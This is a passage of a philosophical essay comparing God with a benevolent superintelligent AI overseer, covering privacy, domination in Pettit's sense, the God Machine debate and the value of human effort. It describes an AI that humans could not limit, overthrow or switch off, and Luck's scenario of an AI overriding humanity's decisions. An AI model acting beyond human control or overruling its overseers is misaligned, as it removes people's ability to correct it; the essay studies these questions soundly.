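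If an AI could look whenever it liked but chose not to, whether people kept their privacy would depend on whether privacy is more about consent or control. Davison imagines that you leave your briefcase at a friend's house, she phones to ask what is in it, and you freely tell her. Without your knowing it, she would have opened the briefcase if you had refused. Davison says she hasn't violated your privacy, although you couldn't have kept the contents from her, and he concludes that violating someone's privacy has more to do with lack of consent than with lack of control. By his standard, a discreet AI takes nothing that people haven't agreed to give, but the numbered argument is about control, so by its standard people would have lost something however discreet the AI was. Whether it is bad to be subject to a power that nobody uses is a question about domination more than privacy.

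Jill's assurance that God won't gossip is harder to extend to an AI, which would have to store what it knew in some physical form. Even if the AI had good intentions, somebody might copy its records, or its operators, if it had any, might read them. So the ordinary reasons for wanting privacy apply to the AI, though not to a perfect being, and a critic of the AI doesn't have to show that privacy is good in itself. A defender could reply that an AI too powerful for humans to resist would guard its records better than any bank or ministry does now. That is plausible, but the AI would have been collecting information for some time before it became that powerful.

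An AI would also infer your thoughts, whereas God would know them directly. This difference protects little of your privacy because, as Davison notes, someone can violate your privacy by forming a well-founded belief that falls short of knowledge. But if the AI hasn't guessed that you are thinking of leaving your husband, you can still choose whether to tell it. Telling it would be the kind of disclosure that Falls-Corbitt and McLain thought we couldn't make to an all-knowing God. However, the AI might wrongly conclude that you were planning to hurt him, while God would never misjudge you.

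Lundgren's suggestion that the right to privacy might hold only against humans seems more plausible for a machine than for a god. If an AI understood nothing and no one read its records, they might affect your privacy no more than papers in a locked safe. But a benevolent AI would form a view of you and treat you accordingly, which makes it hard to compare to a safe.

### Experiments on being monitored by a machine

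*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments in the United States comparing how people react to human and machine monitors. In the first, 107 people each recalled one time when an AI had monitored and evaluated them and one time when a person had.

In the second study, 157 students met on Zoom to think up ideas for a theme park. The researchers told some groups that a research assistant was monitoring them and others that an AI was, though the "AI" was a Zoom account created for the study. After three minutes, every group received a message that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes thinking up attractions alone. When the researchers later asked for feedback, 25 of the 81 students monitored by the "AI" criticised the monitoring, compared with 5 of the 76 monitored by a person.

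The research assistant had spoken to the groups and left the call between visits, while the "AI" had stayed on the call and sent text. So in the third experiment, with 117 people, Schlund and Zitek had both monitors stay on the call and communicate only in writing. Of the 60 people monitored by the "AI", 7 complained, and none of the 57 monitored by the research assistant did. In the fourth experiment, 814 people imagined working in telephone sales for a company that analysed some of their calls, either to evaluate their performance or to give them feedback to help them improve.

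| Experiment | Measure | Machine monitor | Human monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled monitoring | Sense of autonomy (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 3.32 |
| Recalled monitoring | Wish to resist (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 2.93 |
| Theme park | Ideas per person | 6.07 | 8.37 |
| Theme park, matched monitors | Sense of autonomy (1 to 7) | 3.91 | 4.61 |
| Theme park, matched monitors | Ideas per person | 6.18 | 7.74 |
| Imagined job, evaluation | Sense of autonomy (1 to 7) | 2.49 | 2.85 |
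| Imagined job, helpful feedback | Sense of autonomy (1 to 7) | 3.18 | 3.03 |

People felt less free under the machine in every comparison except the last, where they felt slightly freer, a difference that could easily be chance. In the matched theme-park experiment they also felt that the machine invaded their privacy more. Their lower sense of autonomy statistically accounted for the extra complaints there, but not for the smaller number of ideas, which remains unexplained. Schlund and Zitek also cite Raveendhran and Fast (2021), who found that when tracking devices such as smart badges were meant to help people improve, people felt freer if the feedback came from an algorithm rather than a person. One likely reason is that no person was there to think less of them.

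These results don't transfer easily to an overseer that people trust. Schlund and Zitek's explanation is that people expect algorithms to ignore context and misread them, and so feel they must behave in particular ways to be safe. An AI that understood you better than your friends do wouldn't give you that reason to be careful. The researchers registered their plans for three of the experiments in 2021 and 2022, and people's expectations of AI may have changed since. The tasks were also short or imaginary, and none involved a monitor that knew what participants were thinking.

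Participants' feelings are also weak evidence about privacy itself. A person can feel controlled without having lost any privacy, and the woman in the kitchen may have lost hers without feeling anything. Jill would probably rate God highly on every scale in these studies, but William could still ask whether she had lost something.

Schlund and Zitek also compared machine monitors only with human ones and had no unmonitored group. The privacy argument depends on the difference between having an overseer and having none, and testing that difference would require comparing people who trust their monitor with people nobody is watching.

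## Independence under a benevolent superior

If the engineers left sensors out of people's homes, the AI would know less about the residents but could still overrule anything they decided there. An overseer could therefore take away people's independence even if it left them most of their privacy.

People who complain about losing independence may mean any of three things. They may object to being subordinate, which means ranking below someone or serving a purpose he has set. They may object to being answerable, which means having to justify themselves to someone entitled to judge them. Or they may object to being at someone's mercy, which means that he could interfere in their lives and they could not stop him. A private in a well-run army is subordinate to his sergeant but not at his mercy, since a court martial would punish a sergeant who beat him. An elected mayor is answerable to the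 voters, but none of them outranks her. A maid whose employer keeps her passport is at his mercy even in a week when he gives her no orders.

### Being part of someone else's plan

Kahane's complaint about independence is mainly a complaint about being subordinate to God. Lougheed has also argued that God's existence would undermine people's autonomy. We can set out the argument like this:

1. If God exists, he made us, keeps us in existence, and has given us a part in his plan.
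2. Someone who exists to play a part in another person's plan is not fully independent, and is not that person's full moral equal.
3. Independence and full moral equality are good in themselves.
4. So if God exists, we lack two things that are good in themselves, however well he treats us.

Theists can agree that we depend on God but deny that this makes us his servants, since we also depend on the sun without being its servants. The anti-theist will answer that the sun has no plans for us. That seems right, but it means the anti-theist is objecting to God's having a plan for us, not to our dependence on him.

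Even a God with a plan might escape the complaint, depending on the plan. A couple who have a daughter because they hope she will be happy haven't made her their subordinate, but a couple who have one so that somebody will run the farm have come close to doing so, even if they are kind to her and let her leave when she asks. If God made people so that they would flourish, he is more like the first couple.

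The point about moral equality is harder to answer. A chess grandmaster can be much better than you at chess without having a higher moral standing, but most theists think God has the authority to command us and we have none to command him, which is a difference in standing. The theist can still question how much anyone loses by it. Without God, people would have no superior, but they wouldn't be his equals either, and they can be one another's equals whether or not he exists.

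Some theists base God's authority on his having created us, as though he owned what he had made, and others base it on the gratitude we owe him for creating us. Neither could give an AI authority over us, because people would have made the AI. If making someone gave the maker authority, the engineers would have authority over the AI.

### Answering to God

In *Normative Reasons, Epistemic Autonomy, and Accountability to God*, Rickabaugh (2023) examines the objection that accountability to God's commands would crush human autonomy. One form of the objection compares believers to children, who start by doing what their parents tell them and grow up partly by working out for themselves what is right. On this view, an adult who still acts on orders hasn't finished growing up.

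Another form, which goes back to the philosopher James Rachels, concerns worship. Several prominent writers think that worshipping God commits a person to submitting to him unconditionally, which seems to mean giving up deciding for herself. Frederick Choo has argued that unconditional submission doesn't undermine moral autonomy, and Ruloff (2025), in *Moral Autonomy and Unconditional Submission to God*, rejects his argument. But their dispute bears on the value of God's existence only if his existence would oblige us to worship him. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Rickabaugh quotes, thinks it wouldn't. He says he would admire and even be in awe of a perfect God without feeling bound to worship him, because he thinks no quality could make any being worthy of worship. If he is right, God could exist without anybody owing him submission.

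Rickabaugh's own answer is a dilemma about where our reasons for acting come from. He takes autonomy to mean deciding to do something for a reason you came to know through your own thinking. On anti-realist views, reasons depend on us. If they come from our desires, as one such view holds, somebody who wants to obey God can do so autonomously. Rickabaugh concludes that the objection loses its force on anti-realism. On realist views, moral facts hold whatever anyone wants or believes, so they constrain atheists as much as believers. An atheist who thinks that cruelty is wrong in this way can't make it right by choosing to. Russ Shafer-Landau, David Enoch and Wielenberg are realists but not theists, so Rickabaugh thinks they face the same problem.

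This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that free people must invent their own morality, but it doesn't help as much with the complaint about being answerable to someone. A driver may know that she ought to slow down near a school. If a policeman is sitting beside her, she has the same reason to slow down, but she also has to answer to him. An atheist can be bound by moral facts without there being anyone she could disappoint or who could punish her.

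Answering to somebody isn't always a loss, however. A recovering gambler might ask his sister to check his bank statements every month because it helps him live as he thinks he should. Accountability supports his autonomy here, and a theist could say that accountability to God does the same. But the gambler chose his sister and can tell her to stop, whereas nobody chooses to be accountable to God, and Rickabaugh himself notes that this accountability never ends. He says this to question the comparison with children, who grow into adults and sometimes parents, while human beings never grow into anything close to God. An anti-theist could agree and regard this permanence as the worst part of being accountable to God.

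An AI's orders couldn't make anything right or wrong. If an AI told people to stop eating meat, they could still ask whether they ought to, so a believer who obeys God because God's commands create obligations would have no similar reason to obey the machine. People under the AI could keep the kind of autonomy Rickabaugh describes if it explained its reasons and they could judge those reasons for themselves. They would start to lose it if the reasons became too difficult to follow and they had to trust the AI instead. Even if they understood and rejected the reasons, the AI might not let them refuse.

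### Pettit's account of domination

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, and Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, disagree about how bad it would be to live at the mercy of a kind machine. Both start from the work of the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who defends republicanism (unrelated to the American party). On the more familiar idea of negative liberty, you are free as long as nobody prevents you from doing what you want. Pettit thinks you aren't free if somebody could prevent you whenever he liked, even if he never does. He gives the example of a horse whose rider lets it wander where it pleases. The horse isn't free, because it still wears a bridle and the rider could change his mind.

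On Pettit's definition, someone dominates you to the extent that he has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in some of the choices open to you. He can dominate you without ever interfering, because the capacity is enough. The definition also concerns particular choices, so a boss may dominate you at work and nowhere else. Pettit therefore allows that domination varies in intensity and extent.

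In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit calls interference arbitrary when the person responsible can interfere or not as he pleases, and nothing forces him to track the interests of those affected as they themselves judge them. In later work he speaks of interference that the person affected doesn't control. A tax inspector interferes with you, but she doesn't dominate you, because she has to follow rules, you can appeal her decision, and voters can change the rules. A gangster who demands protection money does dominate you, even if he takes less than the inspector. Pettit thinks the ability to contest decisions, through public discussion open to everyone, is what stops a government's power from being arbitrary.

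He also offers a rough test for domination, which he calls the eyeball test. Free citizens can look each other in the eye because none of them has to fear or flatter the others. A tenant who laughs at all her landlord's jokes so that he won't raise the rent probably fails it. As Sparrow points out, the test directly detects only whether people feel dominated, so it relies on them having an accurate sense of how they stand with each other.

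### Whether a friendly AI would be a master

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many people who fear a superintelligence hope to avoid the worst by making it friendly. Sparrow thinks friendliness would not solve the problem, because the pets of kind owners are still pets. He also rejects several arguments that a friendly AI would leave us free.

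One objection is that the AI would interfere only when it was in our interests. He answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that the dictator's power would be compatible with our freedom only if we could resist it.

It might help if the AI asked us what we wanted and then brought it about, like a civil service rather than a parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but says a government that respects its citizens' freedom must do more than listen to them. If it can't convince them, they must be able to check its power and ultimately overthrow it. Writers who worry about superintelligence generally assume that such an AI could thwart any attempt to limit its power, so nobody could overthrow it.

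The most interesting possibility is an AI that is certain never to turn against us, because it will never want to. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he says that the machine could still "eat" us if it wanted to, so we would still be subject to its whims. To keep our freedom, we would need an AI that couldn't act against us, presumably because its design made it impossible for it to want to. He doubts that anybody could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he isn't sure that something so limited would count as an agent. He also worries that fixing the AI's motives would make permanent any mistake it made about our interests.

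Sparrow finally argues that we would fail the eyeball test. He thinks we would have a strong incentive to pander to the AI, much as dogs and cats try to please the people who feed them, and would find it harder to make plans while worrying about how it might respond. He allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, but he insists that we should see the prospect as a threat and not a promise. He also thinks that a real risk of superintelligence is a reason to reconsider AI research altogether.

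The claim that something dominates us because it could harm us if it wanted to is too strong. Any twenty of your neighbours could overpower you if they all wanted to, but they don't dominate you. A republican can reply that your neighbours would have to organise themselves and would face a court afterwards, whereas an all-powerful AI would need nobody's help and would answer to no court. I think this reply works, but it makes the argument depend on our having no recourse against the AI rather than on the AI's power.

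### Luck turns the argument on God

Luck restates the argument in a form that doesn't depend on anything peculiar to machines. Slightly condensed, it says:

1. People should want to be free.
2. Anyone who should want to be free should not want anything to dominate her.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate her.
4. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

He then replaces the superintelligence with God. To keep the comparison fair, he assumes only that God has at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the AI would have, which allows for a God who could intervene in the world but never does. Each of Sparrow's reasons seems to apply. God's kindness doesn't give us control over what he does. He might consult us before doing something drastic, such as flooding the world, but we couldn't remove him if we disagreed. We could hardly pass the eyeball test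 with a being so far above us.

Theists often say that God has already given us control over our lives by giving us free will. Luck observes that free will is necessary but not sufficient for the kind of control Pettit has in mind. This seems right, since a prisoner and the maid whose employer has her passport both have free will but lack that control.

So anyone who wants God to exist has to reject some part of Sparrow's argument. In *Should We Want God Not to Exist?* (2012), Luck and Ellerby defended Nagel's hope that there is no God. Luck now suggests that a pro-theist should reject the premise that we should want to be free, at least in its unqualified form, and he supports this by comparing two possible futures.

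Luck compares two futures in which people use a friendly AI to create technologies that transform humanity. Despite the AI's efforts, people become decadent. They fear that other civilisations will threaten their luxurious lives, so they decide to attack any aliens who have a superintelligent AI or are close to having one. In the first future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity goes on to destroy or dominate all sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is obviously better, even though the AI dominates people in it. We should therefore want an AI that can act against our interests, but never for the wrong reasons.

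Luck calls the resulting ideal optimal freedom. An overseer who aimed at it would give us as much freedom as possible while keeping the ability to interfere when that was right. It wouldn't interfere every time somebody did wrong. Luck thinks it would be wrong to stop a parent who was scolding a child a little too harshly, but right to stop a parent who was burning the child with a cigarette, because only in the second case does the benefit of interfering justify the loss of freedom.

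Few people would prefer the massacre in Luck's example. But the example is about protecting the aliens from us, and anyone who supports having a police force already accepts that it can be right to stop people from killing. Pettit accepts this too, as long as people can contest what the police do. Luck needs a case in which an unaccountable power is right to interfere and no accountable power could do the job. His example may be one, since all of humanity has gone bad and there is nobody left to appeal to. It still gives us no reason to want an overseer who could overrule choices that affect nobody else, such as whom we marry or how much we drink.

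Luck also concedes more to the anti-theist than he seems to. He says we should weigh the value of an intervention against the cost to our freedom, which implies that there is a cost. If we weaken his first premise to say that freedom is one good among others, the argument shows that having God or a friendly AI would be worse in one respect, which is all a narrow anti-theist claims. Optimal freedom gives us a reason to accept the loss, but it doesn't show that nothing is lost. Luck does say at one point that we should object to domination only when it is wrongful, which would mean there is no loss. But if doctors rightly confine a woman to stop an epidemic, she has still lost something, and she can regret it without thinking they should have let her go.

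### Parents, aliens and attitudes to God

Parents are Luck's everyday example of permissible domination. He draws on the philosopher Anca Gheaus (2021), who argues that raising children without domination would require taking away parents' power to act with impunity in ways that don't track their children's interests. She thinks this would deprive children of something more important, adequate care, which includes intimacy with their parents. But she says parents should still choose the least dominating way of raising children that they can.

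Luck claims only that domination is sometimes permissible, not that adults are like children in comparison with God or an AI. Even so, parents' power is easier to justify because it ends when the child grows up, and until then a teacher or a court can sometimes step in. Gheaus's standard is also a problem for anyone who wants to build an all-powerful AI. If a weaker AI that people could switch off would provide most of the same benefits, building that one would be the least dominating arrangement.

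He also asks us to imagine an alien civilisation advanced enough to interfere in our lives whenever it wants, but so benevolent and intelligent that it would do so only when this was right. He finds it suspect to wish that there were no such aliens, and calls the wish a particularly bad case of putting human beings at the centre of everything. I agree that the wish would be odd. But you could be delighted that the aliens exist and still prefer that they couldn't reach us, just as you might like your neighbour but not want him to have a key to your house. God's existence can't be separated from his power over us, because he is essentially all-powerful, but people could have an AI's intelligence and company without making it impossible to remove.

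Luck cites psychological research that links attitudes to God with attitudes to AI. Spatola and Urbanska (2020) report that people seem to draw parallels with divine beings when they think about AI and robots, and Karataş and Cutright (2023) found that thinking about God increased people's acceptance of AI in decision-making. Luck hopes that this positive association will cast doubt on Sparrow's worry about domination. I don't think it does, because people can accept a master without being any freer. Thinking about God may also put people in a more submissive frame of mind, which would explain the finding in a way that suits Sparrow.

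### Where God and the AI come apart

Luck's argument works only if God and the AI are alike in the ways that matter for domination. The most important difference is that God couldn't fail to be good and an AI could.

Sparrow's test is whether the overseer could harm us if it wanted to. An AI could come to want this, but a God who is essentially good couldn't want to wrong us. On the standard account of counterpossibles (conditionals whose "if" clause is impossible), any claim about what God would do if he wanted to wrong us is automatically true, including the claim that he would leave us alone. So the test can't show that we are at God's mercy.

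Whether God dominates us depends on which part of Pettit's account we use. If power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to track our interests, God's power isn't arbitrary, because his own nature forces him to track them. But Pettit says that the power must track our interests as we judge them, and God would presumably go by what was really good for us, which might differ from what we think is good for us when we're drunk, for example. And if the question is whether we control the interference, we plainly don't control God's. Luck quotes a definition by Arnold and Harris (2017), on which power is arbitrary unless effective rules or procedures reliably constrain it and give the weaker party control over how the stronger one uses it. God's goodness would constrain him more reliably than any rule could, but it wouldn't give us any control.

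People who object to being at someone's mercy because of what he might do have no reason, on that ground, to object to a good God. But those who object because someone else has the final say have as much reason to object to God as to an AI overseer. Whether God's goodness also guarantees that we lose nothing overall is a separate question.

Both groups would have grounds to object to an AI overseer. Even if it were always good, nobody could be certain of that beforehand. This uncertainty makes Sparrow's prediction that people would pander to their overseer more convincing for an AI than for God. There is no point in flattering a God who sees through it and will be good to you anyway. Flattering a superintelligence might be just as pointless, but people who weren't sure of that would probably do it to be safe.

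Another difference is that people could decline to build the AI, whereas an anti-theist can only regret that God exists, if he does. Luck compares developing a superintelligence with boarding a plane. We accept a small risk of crashing because we expect to arrive safely. If the best we could hope for was that hijackers would take over the plane and release everybody after a few traumatic days, we would stay at home whatever the odds of a crash. He notes that this assumes the alternatives aren't worse, so we still have to ask what would happen without the AI.

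People would have a choice about whether to build an all-powerful AI, so somebody would also be responsible for the loss of independence. God does nobody an injustice by being all-powerful if he can't help it, but engineers who built an AI that no one could remove would be subjecting everybody to it, including people who had objected. A unanimous vote in favour would help only for a while, because later generations would not have chosen the AI. Contesting a power, in Pettit's sense, also means being able to challenge it after it is in place.

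### Power that is rarely or never used

A benevolent overseer might leave nearly everyone alone. Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson's *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012) describes such an overseer. The God Machine is an immensely powerful computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents them from deciding to commit atrocities. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu defend it against the bioethicist John Harris, who objects that it would take away our freedom. They say it would restrict freedom only slightly. To explain how it works, they imagine a mechanism in your brain that would make you choose rightly if you were ever about to choose wrongly. If you always choose rightly by yourself, the mechanism never does anything.

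Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, replies with cases in which people lose a freedom that they never try to use. Suppose the authorities have secretly cancelled your passport. You are proud of it and like knowing that you could travel, but you never try to, so you never find out. Harris thinks it would be odd to say that this did no harm. He also imagines seriously ill people who keep painkillers so that they can end their lives if they need to, and a God Machine that has replaced the pills with sugar. They might die naturally without ever reaching for the pills, but he thinks they have still lost the ability to choose when and how they die. Or suppose the machine erased Harris's Italian while he slept. He says he would have lost something even if he died before he next tried to speak it.

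Harris also mentions John Locke's case of a man who happily stays in a room to talk to somebody, without knowing that the door is locked. He stays voluntarily, but Locke says he isn't at liberty to leave. Persson and Savulescu rely on similar cases, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, which some philosophers take to show that people can be responsible for what they do even if they couldn't have done anything else. Even if those philosophers are right, Locke's case suggests that the man could be responsible for staying without being free to leave.

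These examples make a good case that you can lose a freedom without noticing, but in each of them the option is already gone, because the passport doesn't work, the pills are sugar, or the door is locked. Someone living under an all-powerful AI that leaves her alone still has her options, so the examples don't show that she has lost any freedom. To test Pettit's claim, suppose instead that your passport is valid, but a clerk can cancel it whenever he likes, without giving a reason, and nobody can overrule him. He is fond of you and will certainly never cancel it. You can go to Portugal tomorrow, although a republican will say that you go only with the clerk's permission.

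You could ask yourself whether you would pay anything to have the clerk's power abolished. If you wouldn't, you probably care about power because of the risk that somebody will use it, and you would lose nothing under an overseer who was certain to use it well. If you would pay even a little, you care about your standing, and neither God's goodness nor an AI's will fully satisfy you. I would pay a little, but I can see why somebody else might not, and I don't know of an argument that shows either of us is mistaken.

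Unlike the clerk, the God Machine takes an option away completely, though hardly anybody wants that option. Luck points out that you are, hopefully, incapable of wanting to torture an innocent child for fun, and that this doesn't make you any less of an agent. Harris would say that your own character is very different from a device that steps in. He holds that being good means choosing, for reasons, not to do wrong, and that the machine makes this choice for you. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* adds that nobody under such a machine could deserve praise for refraining from grave wrongs, which raises the question of whether achievements keep their value under an overseer. In an earlier paper, *Better living through chemistry*, Sparrow used Pettit's account to argue that people might be unfree under the God Machine even though it would act only if they chose to do something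 immoral. He accepted that moral enhancement might in theory be justified anyway.

By Pettit's measure, however, a God Machine able only to prevent atrocities would dominate people less than an all-powerful AI that never did anything. The machine would sometimes act, but it could interfere with only one kind of choice, while the AI could interfere with any choice. This suggests that limiting what an overseer can do protects freedom better than making it reluctant to act.

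Such a limit is difficult to guarantee. Harris argues that any machine worthy of the name would have to think for itself, since it couldn't just follow its inventors' programme. He imagines it concluding that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and arranging for all future children to be born without them. His example is far-fetched, but a machine that had to prevent atrocities would need to decide what counted as one, and it might include abortion or eating meat. If nobody could overrule it, it would set the limits of its own powers.

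## Whether human effort still matters

A machine that could only stop atrocities would leave nearly everything else to people, including treating the sick, teaching children and mending roofs. An overseer without that limit could do all of this better than anyone. People might then see little reason to do the work themselves, even if the overseer never gave an order.

Four anti-theist arguments arise from this question, and each relies on a different feature of God. Because he is all-powerful, he could do whatever we do. Because he allows no gratuitous evil, our failures may leave nobody worse off in the end. If he guarantees final justice, he will make up for every sacrifice. And because he is a supernatural cause, scientists may never fully understand the universe.

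### Work that someone else could have done

The argument from God's power is an argument about redundancy:

1. Whatever good a person brings about, God, if he exists, could have brought it about without her, and at least as well.
2. If someone else could have brought about a good at least as well, it matters less that she did.
3. It is good in itself for a person that what she does matters.
4. So if God exists, everybody has less of something that is good in itself.

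Nobody in the debate doubts God's power, so the argument depends on the second premise, which is false as it stands. A billionaire could pay off your mortgage, but he isn't going to, so it matters a great deal whether you keep up the payments. The premise is more plausible if it is about what someone else would have done rather than what they could have done, but God might never use his power to do our work.

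Even when someone else would have done the job, the person who did it has still achieved something. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay climbed Everest in 1953, and a French expedition had permission to try the following year. Somebody else would probably have reached the top before long, but that doesn't make Hillary and Norgay's climb less impressive. In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement is a difficult process that competently brings about a result. Whether a process is difficult and competent doesn't depend on whether someone else would have succeeded later.

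Medicine is a harder case than mountaineering because doctors work for the sake of the patient's recovery. Suppose a doctor operates through the night on a boy with a ruptured spleen, and he lives. If she had gone home, the overseer would either have saved him or let him die, and she might not know which.

| If she had gone home, the overseer would have | Does she know? | Did his life depend on her? | Does his life give her a reason to stay? |
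|---|---|---|---|
| Saved him | No | No | She thinks so, wrongly |
| Saved him | Yes | No | No |
| Let him die | No | Yes | Yes, since he might die |
| Let him die | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a doctor finds and stops a boy's bleeding, not knowing that an all-powerful overseer would otherwise have saved him, she has still saved him in the ordinary sense. Similarly, when a hospital has a second surgeon on call, we still think the surgeon who operated did something worthwhile. But that surgeon at least spared a colleague a night's work. The doctor spared the overseer nothing, because an all-powerful overseer doesn't get tired.

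Once the doctor knows this, she has much less reason to stay. She could operate for the practice or because she loves the work, but if the overseer would operate more safely, she would be putting the boy at risk for her own sake. Lougheed's idea is that people could feel alone under a hidden God, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they could feel independent in the same way. A God who hid could therefore spare the doctor this discovery, but she would go on believing something false about why her work mattered.

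The discovery would also be good news. If she cares about the boy, she should be glad he was never going to die, and any disappointment would be about her own part in it. Such disappointment wouldn't be foolish, since most of us want to help other people as well as wanting them to be all right. But she would surely not wish his life had been in danger so that she could save it.

Theists usually deny that God would have saved the boy. Most think he rarely intervenes, and if he exists the evidence supports them, because children with ruptured spleens die where there are no surgeons. The theist philosopher Richard Swinburne argues in *Is There a God?* (1996) that God has a good reason for holding back. Swinburne imagines a father who asks his elder son to look after the younger one but intervenes the moment the elder does anything wrong. The elder son could fairly complain that he hadn't been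 given a real share in his father's work. Similarly, a God who wants us to be responsible for one another must sometimes let us fail, so the boy's life really did depend on the doctor.

This answers the redundancy argument, but it limits what else a pro-theist can claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists miracles that help people among the supposed advantages of God's existence. The more such miracles God performs, the less depends on the doctor. A pro-theist can count a few miracles as benefits, but she can't say both that God reliably rescues people and that he leaves their rescue to us.

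She might say instead that our work matters because God cares about it. Mawson, in *Theism and meaning in life*, distinguishes two kinds of significance, which are how much someone cares about a thing and how valuable it is compared with suitable alternatives. He argues that, on certain assumptions, human lives have more of both if there is a God. But someone can care about your work without needing it. A father may treasure his three-year-old's help with a cake he could have made faster alone. The child may be content with that, but an adult might not be if she found out that all her work was like this.

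### Failures that God makes good

If God allows no gratuitous evil but lets patients die when doctors fail, he must have a good enough reason or, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compensate them. An anti-theist can use this against the value of effort:

1. If God exists, he allows no gratuitous evil.
2. So whenever somebody fails to prevent a harm, things turn out no worse in the end than if she had succeeded.
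3. If things turn out no worse when she fails, it doesn't matter in the end whether she succeeds.
4. So if God exists, it doesn't matter in the end whether we succeed in preventing harm.

The second line doesn't follow from the first. A government may be justified in letting people drive even though it knows some of them will die, but each death still makes things worse. Similarly, if God lets us fail because he wants us to have real responsibility, we have that responsibility whether or not we fail. The doctor would have had just as much responsibility if she had saved the boy, and things would have gone better.

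But on this reply, the boy suffers for a good that goes to everyone else, and some philosophers think a perfectly good God wouldn't treat anyone that way. According to Kraay, they accept a patient-centred restriction, which in its strong form means that God permits someone to suffer only if the suffering ultimately benefits that person. If so, the boy will end up better off than if he hadn't suffered, and it becomes hard to say why the doctor should have spared him.

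Maitzen argued in 2009 that this restriction undermines ordinary morality, because it implies that we never have a basic obligation to prevent undeserved, involuntary human suffering, which he finds absurd. Wielenberg goes further in a 2018 chapter that Kraay summarises. He argues that the God of Christianity commands us to love our neighbours, which involves pursuing their good, so if all undeserved and involuntary suffering benefits the sufferer, Christians are morally obliged to inflict some.

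Wielenberg says that a claim makes life absurd if accepting one of its implications would make it difficult or impossible for most people to be happy. He thinks that an obligation to make innocent people suffer has this effect, and that people who recognised it would be miserable whether or not they acted on it. He does not conclude that God would make things worse overall, because God's own existence would add great value and God would make sure that the misery eventually benefited those who felt it. He concludes that we can reasonably hope that God doesn't exist even if his existence would make things better overall.

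The claim that we would be obliged to inflict suffering is the weaker part of this argument. Even if an insurer will pay you more for a broken leg than an unbroken one is worth to you, I may not break your leg without your consent, because it is yours. A theist can say that God's guarantee gives us no more right to harm people than the insurance policy does. But this doesn't explain why anyone should rescue you from an accident. If I know that you will be glad in the end that your leg broke, respect for your choices gives me a reason to ask you before I pull you clear, but perhaps no reason to hurry.

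Under the strong restriction, the doctor knows that God has some benefit in store for the boy, so it wouldn't help a theist to answer that she can't know what it is. The theist does better to weaken the restriction. Marilyn McCord Adams, in *Horrendous Evils and the Goodness of God* (1999), argues that God would ensure that each person's life is a great good to that person on the whole. This doesn't require every particular harm to leave its victim better off. If an airline loses your suitcase and pays you fairly, your year can still be good overall, but you would rather have kept the suitcase. Similarly, if the boy dies and then has a wonderful eternal life, he might still have been better off growing up first, in which case the doctor had a reason to save him.

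### Sacrifices that God repays

Wielenberg's example of a mother who dies to save her child uses the same guarantee, but it concerns what she loses herself:

1. A person truly sacrifices herself only if she ends up worse off overall for someone else's sake.
2. If God guarantees justice in the end, nobody ends up worse off overall for doing good.
3. So if God guarantees justice in the end, nobody can truly sacrifice herself.
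4. It is good that people can truly sacrifice themselves.
5. So God's guarantee deprives us of something good.

The argument depends on God repaying the mother after she dies, which theism alone doesn't guarantee. Many theists believe he will, so the argument is still a fair objection to their hopes.

They could reject the definition of sacrifice. A father who gives up a career on the stage to look after his disabled son may turn out happier than he would have been as an actor. Most people would still say he sacrificed his career, because he gave up something he valued and contentment at home isn't the same thing. Likewise, the mother still loses the years in which her child grows up, even if heaven outweighs them.

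We might also doubt that true sacrifice is worth having. If a lifeboat had reached the mother just in time, nobody would have regretted that her sacrifice was incomplete. People admire her willingness to die for her child, and she can be willing even if God will repay her, as long as she doesn't do it for the repayment. An atheist mother who expects nothing after death gives up everything she thinks she has, even if God then repays her.

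The case is harder if a believer is certain of the reward. Jumping into the sea for your child takes less courage when you know that a lifeboat is waiting. Someone who knew that every good act would leave her better off could still act out of love, but she could never show, even to herself, that she would have done it even if it left her worse off. That seems a loss, though only for people that certain. Most believers who risk their lives are frightened, and they still have to leave people behind.

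### Inquiry in a universe that God made

Some people's efforts aim at finding out how the world works, and God might frustrate them in a way that doesn't depend on redundancy or reward. Maitzen (2018), in *The Problem of Magic*, argues that science could keep getting deeper in a naturalistic universe but would eventually come to a barrier in one that God had made. Lougheed defends a similar objection, known as the complete understanding argument, according to which God's existence makes the world worse with respect to our ability to understand it. Their reasoning is roughly this:

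1. It is good for us to be able to understand the universe ever more deeply.
2. We come to understand it by finding the mechanisms behind what happens.
3. If God exists, the universe depends on his choices, and no mechanism lies behind those.
4. So if God exists, our understanding can go only so deep, and in that respect we are worse off.

Maitzen defines naturalism as the view that every purpose arises from things that have no purpose. On this view, your purpose in buying a ticket arises from the workings of your brain cells, which aren't trying to do anything. On supernaturalism, at least some purposes are fundamental, and he calls anything they bring about without a mechanism "magic". When the illusionist David Copperfield makes the Statue of Liberty disappear, he uses a method that we could study as closely as we liked. But nobody asks how loudly a priest must speak for an exorcism to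 work, because an exorcism isn't supposed to work by any mechanism.

Creation is magic in this sense, since God made the universe from nothing without using laws of nature. Maitzen quotes Augustine, who says that God made heaven and earth because he wished to. Augustine adds that anyone who asks why God wished to is looking for something greater than God's will, and there is nothing greater.

Physicists may already have reached a barrier to explanation, even if God does not exist. On the most popular interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing explains why a uranium atom decays at one moment rather than another. Maitzen replies that other interpretations fit the same data without leaving such events unexplained. This shows only that there may be no barrier. The universe might still have basic laws that nothing deeper explains. So the anti-theist can fairly say that God would make certain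 a limit that is otherwise only possible.

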